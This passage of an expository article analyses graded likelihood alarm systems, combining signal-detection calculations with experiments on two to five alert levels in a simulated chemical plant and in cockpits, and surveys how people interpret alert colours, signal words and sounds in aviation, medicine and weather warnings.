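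Suppose half the plant's containers go to a paint factory, where a miss costs the same as a false response, and half go to a hospital, where a miss costs ten times as much. Per 100 containers of each kind, errors cost at least 79 with the original binary system (30 for the paint factory and 49 for the hospital). They cost 67 with the three-level system, because the operator can ignore yellow lamps for the paint factory and respond to them for the hospital. Under the bell-curve model, even the best single threshold still costs about 78. The three-level system's benefit depends on the operator knowing where each container is going.

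Operators can also have evidence of their own, which affects how strong an alert they need before acting. Meyer and Kuchar give the most that a person and a detector could achieve together if the detector passed on its full reading:

combined d′ = √(person's d′² + detector's d′²)

If the person and the detector each have a d′ of 1, their combined d′ can reach at most 1.41, compared with about 1.3 for a binary alert with the best threshold. Extra levels can at most close this gap. With a weaker detector whose d′ is 0.5, the gap is smaller, 1.12 against 1.08. Extra levels can recover more if the designer set the binary threshold poorly.

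The third situation is one in which the operator has another action to choose from, such as cross-checking.

### Cross-checking as a third action

Medicine has a standard model for choosing among three actions, described in Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A doctor should withhold treatment below a "testing" threshold, order a test between that and a higher "test-treatment" threshold, and treat without testing above the higher one.

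The simplest case for alerts is a check that is always right. Count either kind of error as a loss of 1 and a check as a loss of c. The loss from checking is c whatever the probability p of a problem. Checking beats ignoring the alert when p is greater than c, and it beats responding at once when p is less than 1 − c. The operator should therefore check when p lies between c and 1 − c. If c is greater than 1/2, no such range exists and checking is never worthwhile.

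Machine-learning researchers know this as Chow's rule, a rule for when a classifier should decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability matters little. If c is 0.2, any probability above 0.8 calls for the same action, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. By the same reasoning, splitting red into "red" and "deep red" would not help such an operator.

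The next table shows the lowest total cost of errors and checks per 100 containers in the plant, again calculated for an ideal operator.

| Cost of a check | Binary | Three-level | Four-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| 0.2 | 14.6 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| 0.3 | 21.4 | 18 | 14.4 |
| 0.4 | 28.2 | 18 | 16.2 |
| 0.5 or more | 30 | 18 | 18 |

When a check costs 0.1, the operator should check every alert, so the colours make no difference. At 0.2, the operator in the three-level system should respond to red, check yellow and ignore green. At 0.3, checking yellow costs slightly more than the 29% risk of a miss, so the operator should ignore yellow as well as green. Amber is still worth checking in the four-level system, because a fault is as likely as not and a check is therefore most informative.

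In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, a wrong decision left the operator four points worse off than a right one. Rough figures from the experiment suggest that each check lost the operator about half a point, or about an eighth as much. At that ratio, an ideal operator would lose 9.5 with any of the three systems in the table. Extra levels should become more useful as the loss from each check grows, but *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, by Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, found no benefit over binary alarms when that loss was increased.

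Real checks also make mistakes. Boyles and colleagues stress that a test is useful only if its result could change the treatment. In their example, a doctor should treat tuberculous meningitis if its probability is above 2%, and a negative test result divides the odds of disease by ten. If the probability before the test is above about 17%, it stays above 2% even after a negative result, so the doctor should treat anyway. The paper puts this threshold at about 20%, read from a chart, but 17% is the calculated value.

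The same thing can happen with a red lamp in the plant. Suppose a check finds 80% of faults and never reports one in a sound container. Before the check, the odds that a red-lamp container is faulty are 14 to 2. A clean result divides them by five, to 1.4 to 1, or a 58% chance of a fault. With equal costs, the operator should still respond, so checking a red lamp wastes time. For a yellow lamp in the three-level system, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 29% to about 7%, while a reported fault makes it certain. The result determines what the operator should do, although the check may still not be worth doing.

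The three-action model can understate how useful checking is. Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the model treats every test as positive or negative, whereas many tests give a graded result. The best cut-off for a graded result depends on how likely the disease was before the test, and ignoring this leads doctors to test too little. An operator looking at a heat image can likewise accept a faint hot spot as proof after an amber lamp but require a brighter one after a yellow lamp.

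### Better information and more errors

An extra level can't make an ideal operator worse off. Merging yellow and red into a single lamp is a form of garbling, the mathematical term for blurring a signal or adding noise to it. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) sets out Blackwell's theorem, which implies that garbling never raises the expected payoff of someone who uses the signal optimally, whatever the decision. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) explains that a signal's value can't be negative for such a person because they can always ignore it.

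The payoff in this theorem has to account for the operator's effort, and better information can then lead a rational operator to make more errors. This happens in the plant example when a check lowers the payoff by 0.2 and is always right.

| System | Containers checked | Errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Binary | 68 | 1 | 14.6 |
| Three-level | 52 | 3 | 13.4 |
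| Four-level | 18 | 9 | 12.6 |

Each extra level lets the operator skip checks that are no longer worthwhile. The total cost falls, but errors rise from zero to nine, seven of which are misses. This is efficient if 0.2 is the true cost to everyone. If it reflects only the operator's effort, and other people suffer from the misses, the four-level system does more harm than having no detector.

*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for people who receive advice from an AI system and decide for themselves how much more information to gather. Some advice makes their decisions worse than no advice would. Complete information can't, because it shows the best action in every case. Decisions can therefore get worse and then better again as the advice becomes more informative. A perfect detector in the plant would likewise bring the errors back to zero.

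### When an alert harms its user

Real operators can also lose by giving a signal the wrong weight. In the model by Meyer and Kuchar, the best difference between a person's cut-offs after an alert and after silence depends only on the detector's hit rate and false-alert rate. With β now measured at the person's cut-off instead of the detector's, the best difference is:

ln β after silence − ln β after an alert = ln[hit rate ÷ false-alert rate] + ln[(1 − false-alert rate) ÷ (1 − hit rate)]

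A person who shifts too little performs much as they would alone. If they shift far too much, their own evidence hardly counts and they perform like the detector alone, so trusting a weak detector too much does harm.

For example, take a person with a d′ of 1 and a detector with a d′ of 0.5, which has about 60% hits and 40% false alerts. Suppose half of all events are real problems and both errors cost the same. The formula gives a best difference of 0.8. Working through the model for 1,000 events gives these results:

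| Weight the person gives the alert | Errors |
|---|---|
| None | 309 |
| The best weight | 295 |
| Twice the best weight | 306 |
| Four times the best weight | 358 |
| Complete trust | 401 |

Using the detector can save this person at most 14 errors, while trusting it completely adds 92. Giving it more than roughly twice the best weight leads to more errors than ignoring it.

When the detector is much more sensitive than the person, the person adds almost nothing. If the detector's d′ is 2 and the person's is 1, the pair can reach a d′ of at most about 2.06. A person who often overrules such a detector makes the pair perform worse than the detector alone.

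In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people usually gave too little weight to good signals and too much to worthless ones. Their model covers only binary alerts, but the same weighting problem arises with every extra level. When the yellow lamp is lit in the three-level plant, the chance of a fault is 29%, compared with 30% for containers overall, so the lamp should hardly affect the operator's judgement of the other evidence. An operator who takes yellow as a mild form of red will give it too much weight.

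## Experiments with two, three, four and five levels

An extra level can't harm an operator who reads every lamp correctly, but a real operator might respond to some yellow lamps and ignore others for no clear reason. Researchers have tested the effect of extra levels mostly in the simulated chemical plant and in simulated cockpits. Students in the plant experiments who couldn't check the containers made fewer errors with three or four levels than with two, but a third level brought no general benefit in the cockpit.

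### The first tests

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested their own proposal in 1988. Participants did a tracking task and also decided whether four numbers on a display came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" state. A simulated monitoring system indicated how likely a signal was, using colours or a synthetic voice. Two of its four levels were grades of the no-alert state, which left only two grades of alert. Wiczorek and Manzey report in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* that the levels improved decisions only under high workload and did not improve performance on the tracking task. They treat the study as exploratory because it had only four participants.

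Two later studies used more levels. *The more the better?* (Balaud and Manzey, 2015) describes a 1991 study in which Shurtleff compared a binary system with systems of four, six and eight levels. The number of levels mattered only when the task was difficult, and people then did better with four or eight levels than with two. In 2002, St. John and Manes found that a six-level system worked better than a binary one in a visual search task. *Do we really need more stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2019) notes that neither study included a three-level system. The gain may therefore have come simply from having more than two levels.

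Ernesto Bustamante and his co-workers worked mainly with three levels. Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, found that people with graded alerts answered fewer alerts overall than people with binary alerts, but more of the true ones and fewer of the false ones. In a 2008 study, Bustamante found a benefit under low workload too.

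Bustamante expected this result because people tend towards probability matching, which leads them to answer nearly all strong alerts and few weak ones. On the plant's figures, with 30 faulty containers in every 100, a perfect matcher would make about 34 errors with the binary system, 26 with three levels and 23 with four. An ideal operator who counts both kinds of error equally would not gain from the fourth level.

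### Three levels against two

Wiczorek and Manzey gave 60 participants the plant's two tasks, ordering chemicals and deciding which containers to repair. A container arrived every eight seconds, and each participant judged 100 of them. Half the participants had no way to check a container. Some of these had a binary system whose red lamp had a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.43, and the others had a system with a red lamp (PPV 0.88) and an amber one (PPV 0.29). Participants practised on 60 containers to learn how far to trust each lamp, and heard a sound after every wrong decision during practice.

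Participants with the binary system answered about 70% of their alerts. Those with three levels answered 47% overall, including 99% of the red lamps but only 31% of the amber ones. They made fewer wrong decisions and had more time for ordering chemicals. The cry-wolf effect moved to the amber lamp, where ignoring an alert is usually right.

Participants also rated the three-level system as more trustworthy, although both systems used the same detector. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that a false amber alert doesn't feel like a mistake. The message beside it read "possibly too high", which is consistent with the container being sound.

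They also write that the levels reduced both misses and false responses, but the response rates don't support the claim about misses. A participant who answers 70% of binary alerts misses about 10 faults per 100 containers, including one marked green. A participant who answers 99% of red lamps and 31% of amber ones misses 11 or 12. On these figures, the whole improvement came from a drop in needless repairs, from about 27 to 13 or 14.

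### A fourth level

Wiczorek and colleagues compared two, three and four levels, using the settings in the worked example above. Their 44 students practised on 100 containers and then learned the true PPV of each lamp. They could not check the containers. A miss and a needless repair lost them the same number of points.

| System | Lamp | PPV | Alerts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Red | 0.43 | 38 of 68 |
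| Three-level | Red | 0.88 | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 0.29 | 12 of 52 |
| Four-level | Red | 0.88 | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 0.50 | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 0.18 | 1 of 34 |

These averages are enough to estimate the errors. The students could judge only by the lamp, so they couldn't tell a true yellow alert from a false one. For each colour, they should therefore have given each answer at the same rate for faulty and sound containers. The next table gives the result per 100 containers and counts the one faulty container marked green as a miss. Small differences in the totals are due to rounding.

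| System | Needless repairs | Misses | Total errors | Lowest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 21.8 | 13.8 | 35.6 | 30 |
| Three-level | 10.5 | 12.5 | 23.1 | 18 |
| Four-level | 8.8 | 9.8 | 18.6 | 18 |

The estimates are in the same order as the measured results. Students made significantly fewer wrong decisions with four levels than with three, and fewer with three than with two. They also made significantly fewer needless repairs with three or four levels than with two. Misses did not differ significantly between the groups. With about 15 students per group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a drop of four misses, but it gives no firm evidence that adding levels helps people catch more faults.

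Students made five or six more errors than necessary with both the binary and three-level systems (last column). The improvement from two levels to three therefore came from the better information in the red lamp, not from better use of it. The lowest possible total is 18 errors with either three or four levels, so the improvement from three to four came from better use of the lamps. With three levels, students responded to 12 of the 52 yellow lamps, which added about five errors. With four levels, they ignored the yellow lamp almost completely. They responded to only some of the amber alerts, but half of those alerts were true, so any response rate would have given the same number of errors.

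The extra levels didn't affect the other task. Students answered 38, 28 and 29 alerts in the three groups, not a significant difference, and completed about the same number of orders in each.

### Four lamps treated as two

The students in the four-level group treated yellow much like green and amber much like red, so Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that only the middle threshold had mattered. If so, a binary system with that single threshold should work as well as the four-level system.

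Zirk and colleagues tested the idea by adding such a system to the other three. Its red lamp had a PPV of 0.69. Sixty students took part, and 59 supplied usable data. They too saw the detector's true record after practising on 100 containers. Zirk and colleagues then calculated a combined d′ for each student and detector.

Students with the strict binary system had a higher joint d′ than any other group. They also missed the fewest faults, although their detector gave no alert for about seven faulty containers in every 100, compared with one for the other systems. Everyone in this group had the same number of misses and the same number of needless repairs, which suggests that they repaired every container with a red lamp and no others. Students with the lenient binary system received an alert for almost every fault but ignored many of those alerts.

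The four-level system also gave a significantly higher joint d′ than the lenient binary one. The three-level system had a higher average rank than the lenient binary system, but the difference was not significant. Wiczorek and Manzey summarize a related 2009 study by Clark, Peyton and Bustamante, in which a three-level system with a lenient first threshold did no better than a binary system with a strict one.

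The 14 students in the four-level group differed in how far they reduced the four levels to two. Ten ignored at least 90% of the yellow alerts, as if they were green. About half answered at least 90% of the amber alerts, as if they were red, but others treated amber as a separate level.

The two experiments may not be independent. They use the same detector settings, and the three groups they have in common appear to add up to 44 students in each. If those are the same students, only the strict binary group is new evidence.

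How well the strict threshold works also depends on the plant's conditions. Three containers in ten were faulty, and a miss was no worse than a needless repair. By the earlier calculation, the four-level system does better than the strict binary one once a miss is about five times as bad as a needless repair. Zirk and colleagues doubt that designers would install a system that gives no warning for a known share of faults, since the designers might be held responsible for the consequences. They recommend four levels as a compromise, because the detector still flags nearly every fault and most people respond sensibly.

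### A fifth level

Balaud and Manzey compared three, four and five levels with 48 participants, who also had to exchange coolant as a third task. Their three-level system had a red lamp and an orange one with a PPV of 0.25. For the four-level system, they split the orange alerts between an orange lamp with a PPV of 0.55 and a less reliable yellow one. For the five-level system, they also split the yellow alerts, into orange-yellow and yellow. Participants learned how reliable the lamps were from 50 practice containers.

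With three levels, participants answered 99% of red lamps and 17% of orange ones. With four, they answered 97% of both red and orange lamps but only 15% of yellow ones. These responses fell into two groups more clearly than in the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues. With five, participants nearly always answered the orange lamp, mostly ignored the yellow one, and answered the added lamp between them 36% of the time.

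According to the abstract, people made more correct decisions with four or five levels than with three. The results in the full paper, which de Waard, Sauer and colleagues (2015) published in *Proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society Europe Chapter*, are more mixed. From three levels to four, correct repairs rose from 17.6% to 26.3% of alerts, but needless repairs rose by almost exactly the same amount, from 9.3% to 18.2%, which cancelled out the gain. When an orange lamp has a PPV of 0.55, nearly half of its alerts are false, so people who repair every container it flags make nearly as many errors as people who repair none.

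Balaud and Manzey put more weight on the correct repairs, because a miss is usually more harmful than a false response. That is a good argument in a real plant, but their participants lost two cents for either kind of error, so the fourth level earned them almost nothing extra.

The fifth level changed neither figure by more than 0.1 points. It also did not affect the other two tasks or the workload participants reported in a questionnaire. Balaud and Manzey conclude that four levels are best. A more cautious reading is that the fifth level did no measurable good or harm with 16 people in each group.

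### What predicts a response

The plant experiments used different numbers of levels, but they fall into a fairly regular pattern when each lamp is sorted by its PPV.

| PPV | System and lamp | Alerts answered | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | Four-level, yellow | 3% | Wiczorek and colleagues |
| 0.25 | Three-level, orange | 17% | Balaud and Manzey |
| 0.29 | Three-level, yellow | 23% | Wiczorek and colleagues |
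| 0.29 | Three-level, amber | 31% | Wiczorek and Manzey |
| 0.43 | Binary, red | 56% | Wiczorek and colleagues |
| 0.43 | Binary, red | 70% | Wiczorek and Manzey |
| 0.50 | Four-level, amber | 67% | Wiczorek and colleagues |
| 0.55 | Four-level, orange | 97% | Balaud and Manzey |
| 0.88 | Three-level, red | 99% | Wiczorek and Manzey |
| 0.88 | Three- and four-level, red | 100% | Wiczorek and colleagues |

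People mostly ignored lamps with a PPV of 0.25 or less and responded to nearly all those with a PPV of 0.55 or more. Response rates for lamps between those values were mixed. The PPV of the lit lamp seems to matter more than the number of other lamps on the panel. An added level with a PPV between 0.3 and 0.5 should therefore produce divided responses, while levels outside that range should produce fairly uniform ones.

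This pattern comes from a few small groups in one simulation, and colour may have contributed to it. The binary system's lamp was red, and its message stated flatly that the molecular weight was too high, although this was true less than half the time. People might respond less often to a yellow lamp with the same PPV and a more cautious message.

### Pilots who could see the traffic

The main evidence against a third level comes from Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*. They ran two experiments, each with 12 student pilots. As a stand-in for flying, the pilots used a joystick to hold a drifting cursor inside a target. They also watched a small traffic display for conflicts, meaning aircraft that would pass within three miles. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and a little over half of the 80 in each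 condition were conflicts.

The binary alert was either a red border on the display or a voice repeating "conflict". The three-level version added an amber border or the word "traffic" for aircraft that would pass at three or four miles, the hardest cases to judge. Every pilot used both versions on consecutive days. The detector's threshold was more lenient in the second experiment.

In the first experiment, adding a third alert level had no overall effect on how fast pilots responded or how accurately they detected conflicts. Pilots responded faster with three levels than with two when the flying task was easy, but slower when it was hard. Their tracking error was about 7% larger with three levels, and most of that increase came from the visual version.

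The second experiment also found no overall effect on response time. Pilots were slower with three levels only when the flying task was hard and the alert was visual. Three levels also made them less accurate when the flying task was hard. Tracking error did not differ this time.

*Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into a Multi-Task Situations* (Colcombe, 2006) reports four experiments with a similar display, some of which replaced the flying task with a memory task. More false alerts led to worse tracking and worse memory, and a third level did not make up for this. In the article with Wickens, tracking was better with the lenient threshold, so the results differ on how false alerts affect flying, but in neither work did the third level help. Because the two works share an author and a type of display, they are closer to one line of evidence than to two independent findings.

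The detector's record may explain the lack of benefit. The next table, calculated from the published counts, shows the share of aircraft at each level that were real conflicts.

| Signal | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, alert | 78% | 72% |
| Binary, no alert | 29% | 18% |
| Three-level, strong alert | 81% | 71% |
| Three-level, middle level | 48% | 50% |
| Three-level, no alert | 28% | 14% |

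Adding a level raised the positive predictive value (PPV) of the red lamp from 0.43 to 0.88 in the chemical plant, but in the cockpit the strong alert was hardly more trustworthy than the binary alert it replaced. An amber signal meant that there was about a 50% chance of a conflict, and it appeared for the aircraft that pilots found hardest to judge. Pilots therefore had an extra signal to interpret and gained almost no certainty from the other two.

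Wiczorek and Manzey also doubt that a system of this kind counts as a likelihood alarm system, because the middle level marked a range of distances. The objection has some merit, since "nearly too close" and "possibly a conflict" are different messages. But the chance of a conflict did differ between the levels, so pilots who had learned this could have used them as likelihood information.

The pilots also had evidence that the students in the plant lacked, because they could look at the traffic display at any time and judge an aircraft's path for themselves. In the second experiment their average d′ was 3.38, more than twice the detector's. People who judge that much better than the detector have little to gain from more alert levels.

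### When operators can check first

The other half of Wiczorek and Manzey's participants could check a container before deciding. A click opened a picture with 15 green marks if the container was sound and 16 if it was faulty. The check took some time, but anyone who counted correctly always got the right answer.

Participants with the binary system checked 92% of their alerts and repaired only 1% of the containers without checking. Participants with three levels responded to amber lamps in exactly the same way, but when the lamp was red, they repaired 63% of the containers without checking and checked the other 37%. Checking sharply reduced wrong decisions in both groups, and the advantage of three levels disappeared.

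The third level still saved time, as participants completed more orders with three levels than with two across the groups with and without a check. The abstract also states that checking reduced the number of orders only for users of the binary system. The statistics don't support that, because the test of whether the effect of checking differed between the systems was far from significant.

Trust rose over the session among users of the binary system but fell among users of the three-level one. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that people judged the system by what they saw when they checked its alerts. Users of the three-level system checked nearly all the amber alerts, which were mostly false, and skipped many of the red ones, which were mostly true, so their checks would have made the detector look worse than it was.

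In Bustamante's 2008 study, by contrast, access to further evidence helped users of the binary system but not users of the graded one. Checking that evidence still left at least a 12% chance of error. Wiczorek and Manzey think users of graded alerts may have seen little point in the extra effort.

### Why the results differ

Workload doesn't account for the pattern, although researchers have discussed it more than any other explanation. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz found that levels helped only when the tracking task was hard. Wickens and Colcombe found that a third level did harm when the tracking task was hard. Balaud and Manzey gave participants three tasks at once and found that the number of levels didn't affect the workload they reported. A busy operator has more to gain from knowing which alerts to skip but less time to work out what amber means, and either effect could be larger.

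A more promising explanation is that participants knew different things about the lamps. Students in the plant experiments either saw the true PPVs or judged 50 or more practice containers with feedback. The pilots had three three-minute practice blocks and were told only that the automation could miss conflicts or give false alerts, so they may never have learned that half of the amber alerts were true. Knowledge of the exact PPV may also explain why students responded to two-thirds of the amber lamps at a PPV of 0.50 in one plant experiment, but to nearly all of the orange lamps at 0.55 in another. The first group knew that an amber alert was equally likely to be true or false, so they had no reason to prefer either response. The second group had learned from practice and may have remembered only that the orange lamp was usually right. They also had an extra task, which made people respond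 more readily without checking in the earlier experiments by Manzey and colleagues.

The incentives also differed. The students lost money for each wrong decision and earned money for each order, so ignoring a weak alert paid off directly. The pilots received an hourly wage and were told to put slightly more emphasis on flying than on detecting conflicts. Both arrangements encouraged some attention to each task, but the pilots' pay did not depend on how many alerts they answered.

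No experiment described here varied these conditions one at a time. The difference in how much more reliable the strong alert became probably deserves the most weight, because it is large and follows from the designs. Designers can also calculate this improvement before building anything. If adding a middle level would leave the strong alert about as reliable as before, the experiments give little reason to expect a benefit.

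### Signs of confusion

Critics of extra levels worry that a middle level leaves people unsure what to do. In the plant experiments, researchers recorded what participants did but did not ask whether they felt unsure, so confusion is one possible reason for their behavior.

The closest thing to a direct sign of confusion is a user answering some alerts from a lamp and ignoring others. In the experiment by Zirk and colleagues, most users of the three-level system did this with yellow alerts. Individual students showed the pattern, so it did not come from averaging people with opposite habits. It looks like indecision, and it led to errors. But most users of the lenient binary system responded to its red lamp in the same way, so a middle level is not the only cause. Some students may also have deliberately matched their response rate to the lamp's accuracy, believing it fair to answer about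 a third of the alerts from a lamp that was right about a third of the time.

Collapsing levels is less clearly a form of confusion. People who treat yellow as green and amber as red are using a simple rule that was close to the best one available in the plant. They lose the distinctions the designer added, which would matter if amber called for its own action, such as a check. But in these experiments, the students who collapsed the levels could only repair a container or leave it.

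Only the cockpit experiments showed a delay, since the plant experiments did not report response times. Slower answers may reflect doubt, but they can also be sensible, because a conflict becomes easier to judge as the aircraft gets closer. Wickens and Colcombe had also predicted that pilots would take longer over middle-level alerts to protect their flying. In the first experiment, however, pilots flew worse with three levels, so responding more slowly did not give them better control of the aircraft. This makes it less likely that the delay was harmless.

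## How people read the colours, words and sounds that mark a level

Students in the plant experiments learned what their lamps meant before the test. Outside the laboratory, people usually have to work out what a level means from its colour, word or sound. Someone can see that a lamp is amber and still not know whether amber means "less likely", "less serious" or "later". This problem is separate from the mixed responses to uncertain alerts in those experiments, because a student who answered some yellow lamps and ignored others may have known exactly what yellow meant.

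### What the levels officially mean

Airliner cockpits have one of the clearest schemes. The US aviation regulator requires red for warnings, amber or yellow for cautions, and any colour except red or green for advisories (FAA, 2022). The level depends on how soon the crew must respond. A warning needs an immediate response, a caution needs a later one, and an advisory may need none. The regulator also limits other uses of red, amber and yellow on the flight deck so that the colours keep their meaning.

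Older cockpit rules are vaguer. For large helicopters, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Warning, caution, and advisory lights* reserves amber for "the possible need for future corrective action", and the UK CAA's *CS 22 1322 Warning, caution and advisory lights* uses the same wording for gliders. The phrase combines likelihood ("possible") with time ("future"), so a pilot who knows the definition still can't tell whether an amber lamp means "you will have to act later" or "you may never have to act". In 2010 the FAA replaced the equivalent rule for airliners, which had not changed since 1977.

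Patient monitors, ventilators and infusion pumps follow an international standard, IEC 60601-1-8, which has three alarm priorities. High-priority alarms flash red, medium-priority alarms flash yellow, and low-priority alarms show a steady yellow or cyan light. The priority depends on how badly the patient could be hurt and how soon, not on how likely the alarm is to be true. A medium-priority alarm can therefore mean that a fatal problem is developing slowly, that a reversible injury could follow within minutes, or that minor discomfort is about to begin.

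A nurse can usually tell which of these applies by reading the message beside the light. Under the standard, the colour mainly shows which alarm to look at first. Problems arise when people rely on the colour alone.

### Yellow in three places

Even one organisation can give a colour several meanings. The National Hurricane Center, part of the US National Weather Service, maps places where tropical storms may form. A yellow X on its map marks a system with a low chance of developing. Until 2026 it also marked systems with almost no chance, but the Center now gives these a grey X to reduce confusion, as WLRN's *See the changes in store for the 2026 hurricane season* (2026) reports. In email briefings from the Weather Service's western offices, yellow means that a storm will have a low impact. In Alaska, regional websites used yellow for advisories, according to Eastern Research Group's *Support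 for the Hazard Simplification Project Phase V* (2019), a study for the Weather Service. These advisories are for events that are almost certain but not very serious.

In *Do Advisories, Warnings, or Color Coding Matter to Risk Perception*, Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues tested whether people keep impact and likelihood apart. They gave 17 emergency managers 16 briefings about snow and wind storms. The first eight briefings contained only text, but in the other eight, ten of the managers also saw a coloured band that graded the storm's impact from yellow for low to purple for extreme. The band did not show how likely the storm was.

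These ten managers nevertheless rated the storms as less likely when the band was there. Their average rating fell from 72 to 65 on a 100-point scale, with the drop coming at the yellow and orange levels. This would make sense if they read "low impact" partly as "probably won't happen". But the sample is very small, and all ten saw the plain text first, so they may have become less alarmed as they went along. The other seven managers, whose later briefings had the words "advisory" or "warning" instead of colours, showed no similar fall, but seven people are too few to rule out that explanation.

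In a second experiment with 117 members of the public, the impact colours had no effect on likelihood ratings, possibly because these participants could look up a definition of each level at any time, while the managers had only a key that paired each colour with a word such as "low". As intended, the colours helped participants separate mild storms from extreme ones more sharply, with severity ratings that ranged from 19 at yellow to about 85 at purple. Adding "advisory" or "warning" instead raised severity ratings overall, from 50 to 58.

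Both groups also rated the more serious storms as more likely when they had only the text. Some forecasts may have sounded more definite than others, but the pattern suggests that seriousness affects people's estimates of likelihood even without a colour to mislead them.

Designers can't count on people ranking colours in the same order either. Gulacsik and colleagues note that most earlier studies found inconsistent rankings. Orange can also look red on one screen and yellow on another, and some people are colour-blind. The Department of Transportation (2013) suggests checking that red looks red and amber looks amber in real cockpit lighting.

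### Danger, warning, caution

American standards for safety labels use three signal words. "Danger" marks a hazard that will kill or seriously injure someone who doesn't avoid it. "Warning" marks one that could do so, and "caution" marks one that could cause a minor or moderate injury. "Warning" therefore differs from "danger" in the likelihood of harm and from "caution" in its severity.

Michael Wogalter and other researchers have asked people to rate how hazardous a product seems with different words on its label. People generally rate "danger" above "warning" and "caution", but several studies found little or no difference between the latter two. Readers therefore tend to miss the distinction between a possible death and a possible minor injury. "Warning" is also the top level in a cockpit but only the second level on a tin of solvent, so knowing one scheme can lead someone to misread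 another.

Words for probability are hardly more precise. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to describe a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the analysts, had meant odds of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Defining the words that mark a level does not ensure that people read them as intended. In 2009, David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked people to interpret sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%, but readers typically took it to mean much less, even when they could consult the definitions. Their interpretations were closer to the panel's definition when a number appeared next to the word.

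In 2011, Adam Harris and Adam Corner found that people took the same probability phrase to mean a higher probability when it described a severe event than when it described a more neutral one. Operators will therefore read "possible" as more likely in an alert about an explosion than in one about a worn bearing. The students who read "possibly too high" beside an amber lamp had learned from practice what probability "possibly" stood for, but a new operator would have to judge from the word alone.

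### How urgent a sound seems, and how many sounds people can learn

Unlike colours and words, a sound can feel urgent to someone who has never learned what it means. In the early 1990s, the psychologist Judy Edworthy and her colleagues found that faster pulses and higher pitch make a sound seem more urgent, and that speed is especially effective. Designers can use such results to give the most urgent sound to the most urgent situation, a practice called urgency mapping. The medical standard similarly gives a high-priority alarm a burst of ten pulses, a medium-priority alarm three, and a low-priority alarm one or two.

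Urgency mapping makes people hurry without conveying the reason. A fast, high-pitched alarm could mean that the problem is almost certain, that it is very serious or that little time is left. The last reading is the most natural, so a likelihood alarm system that uses urgent sounds for its most reliable level may rush operators who have plenty of time.

The number of different sounds also limits how well people can recognise them. In 1993, Momtahan, Hétu and Tansley played recordings of a Canadian hospital's alarms to the staff responsible for them. On average, operating-room staff could identify only 10 to 15 of 26 alarms, depending on their job, and intensive-care nurses 9 to 14 of 23, even though they heard the alarms every working day. But they had trouble telling which device or problem a sound belonged to, which is little evidence of whether they could have learned three sounds for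 three levels.

Cockpit designers limit the number of sounds by using them mainly to mark the alert level. The Department of Transportation recommends one unique tone for all master warnings and another for all master cautions. A pilot who hears either tone knows how quickly to respond and reads the display to find out what is wrong. Warnings and cautions must also reach the crew through at least two senses, so a pilot who doesn't notice a lamp should still hear the tone.

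When a sound has to identify the problem, it helps if the sound resembles that problem. An earlier version of the medical standard gave each type of problem its own short melody, and nurses and students found the melodies hard to learn. Edworthy and colleagues later tested sounds that imitate what they stand for, such as a heartbeat for a heart problem. People learned these much more easily, and a 2020 amendment to the standard adopted the approach.

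### The five-colour terrorism scale

Two American alert schemes for the public show how a set of levels looks to someone who has only the colour or the word. They can't show how an operator would respond, because members of the public aren't trained on the alerts as pilots and nurses are, and they rarely find out whether an alert was justified.

In March 2002, after the 11 September attacks, the US government introduced the Homeland Security Advisory System. It had five levels: green for low, blue for guarded, yellow for elevated, orange for high and red for severe. Under the presidential directive that created the system, a higher level meant a greater risk of attack, and risk included both how likely an attack was and how serious it could be. So a rise from yellow to orange could mean that an attack had become more likely, that it might be worse, or both.

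The level also changed little. In nine years the national level never fell below yellow, so two of the five colours went unused. Red was used once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain to the United States. An alert level that stays the same for months gives people no new information, and a change from yellow to orange gave most travellers nothing extra to do.

The government replaced the scale in April 2011 with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which had two alert levels. "Elevated" meant a credible threat, and "imminent" meant a credible, specific and impending one. Each alert would describe the threat, suggest what people could do and expire on a stated date. The new alerts also contained far more information, so the change was not a clean test of two levels against five. People still seemed to remember the old colours in 2018 and 2019, when participants in the Weather Service's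 focus groups objected that coloured weather warnings could be confused with them.

### Watch, warning and advisory

US weather forecasters use three main terms for dangerous weather. According to the National Weather Service's *NWS Hazard Simplification Project*, a watch means that an event threatening life or property is possible, and a warning means that such an event is happening or about to happen. An advisory means that a less serious event is happening or about to happen. A warning therefore differs from a watch in certainty and from an advisory in severity. None of the three covers a less serious event that is only possible.

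The Weather Service surveyed the public in 2017 and 2018 and received nearly 8,600 responses. In one of the winter weather surveys, people chose among three meanings for each term. Eastern Research Group reported the results, shown here with the correct answers in bold.

| Term | Possible, may be dangerous | Certain, may be dangerous | Certain, not directly dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter Storm Watch | **70.6%** | 18.6% | 10.8% |
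| Winter Storm Warning | 43.9% | **43.1%** | 13.0% |
| Winter Weather Advisory | 60.6% | 24.9% | **14.5%** |

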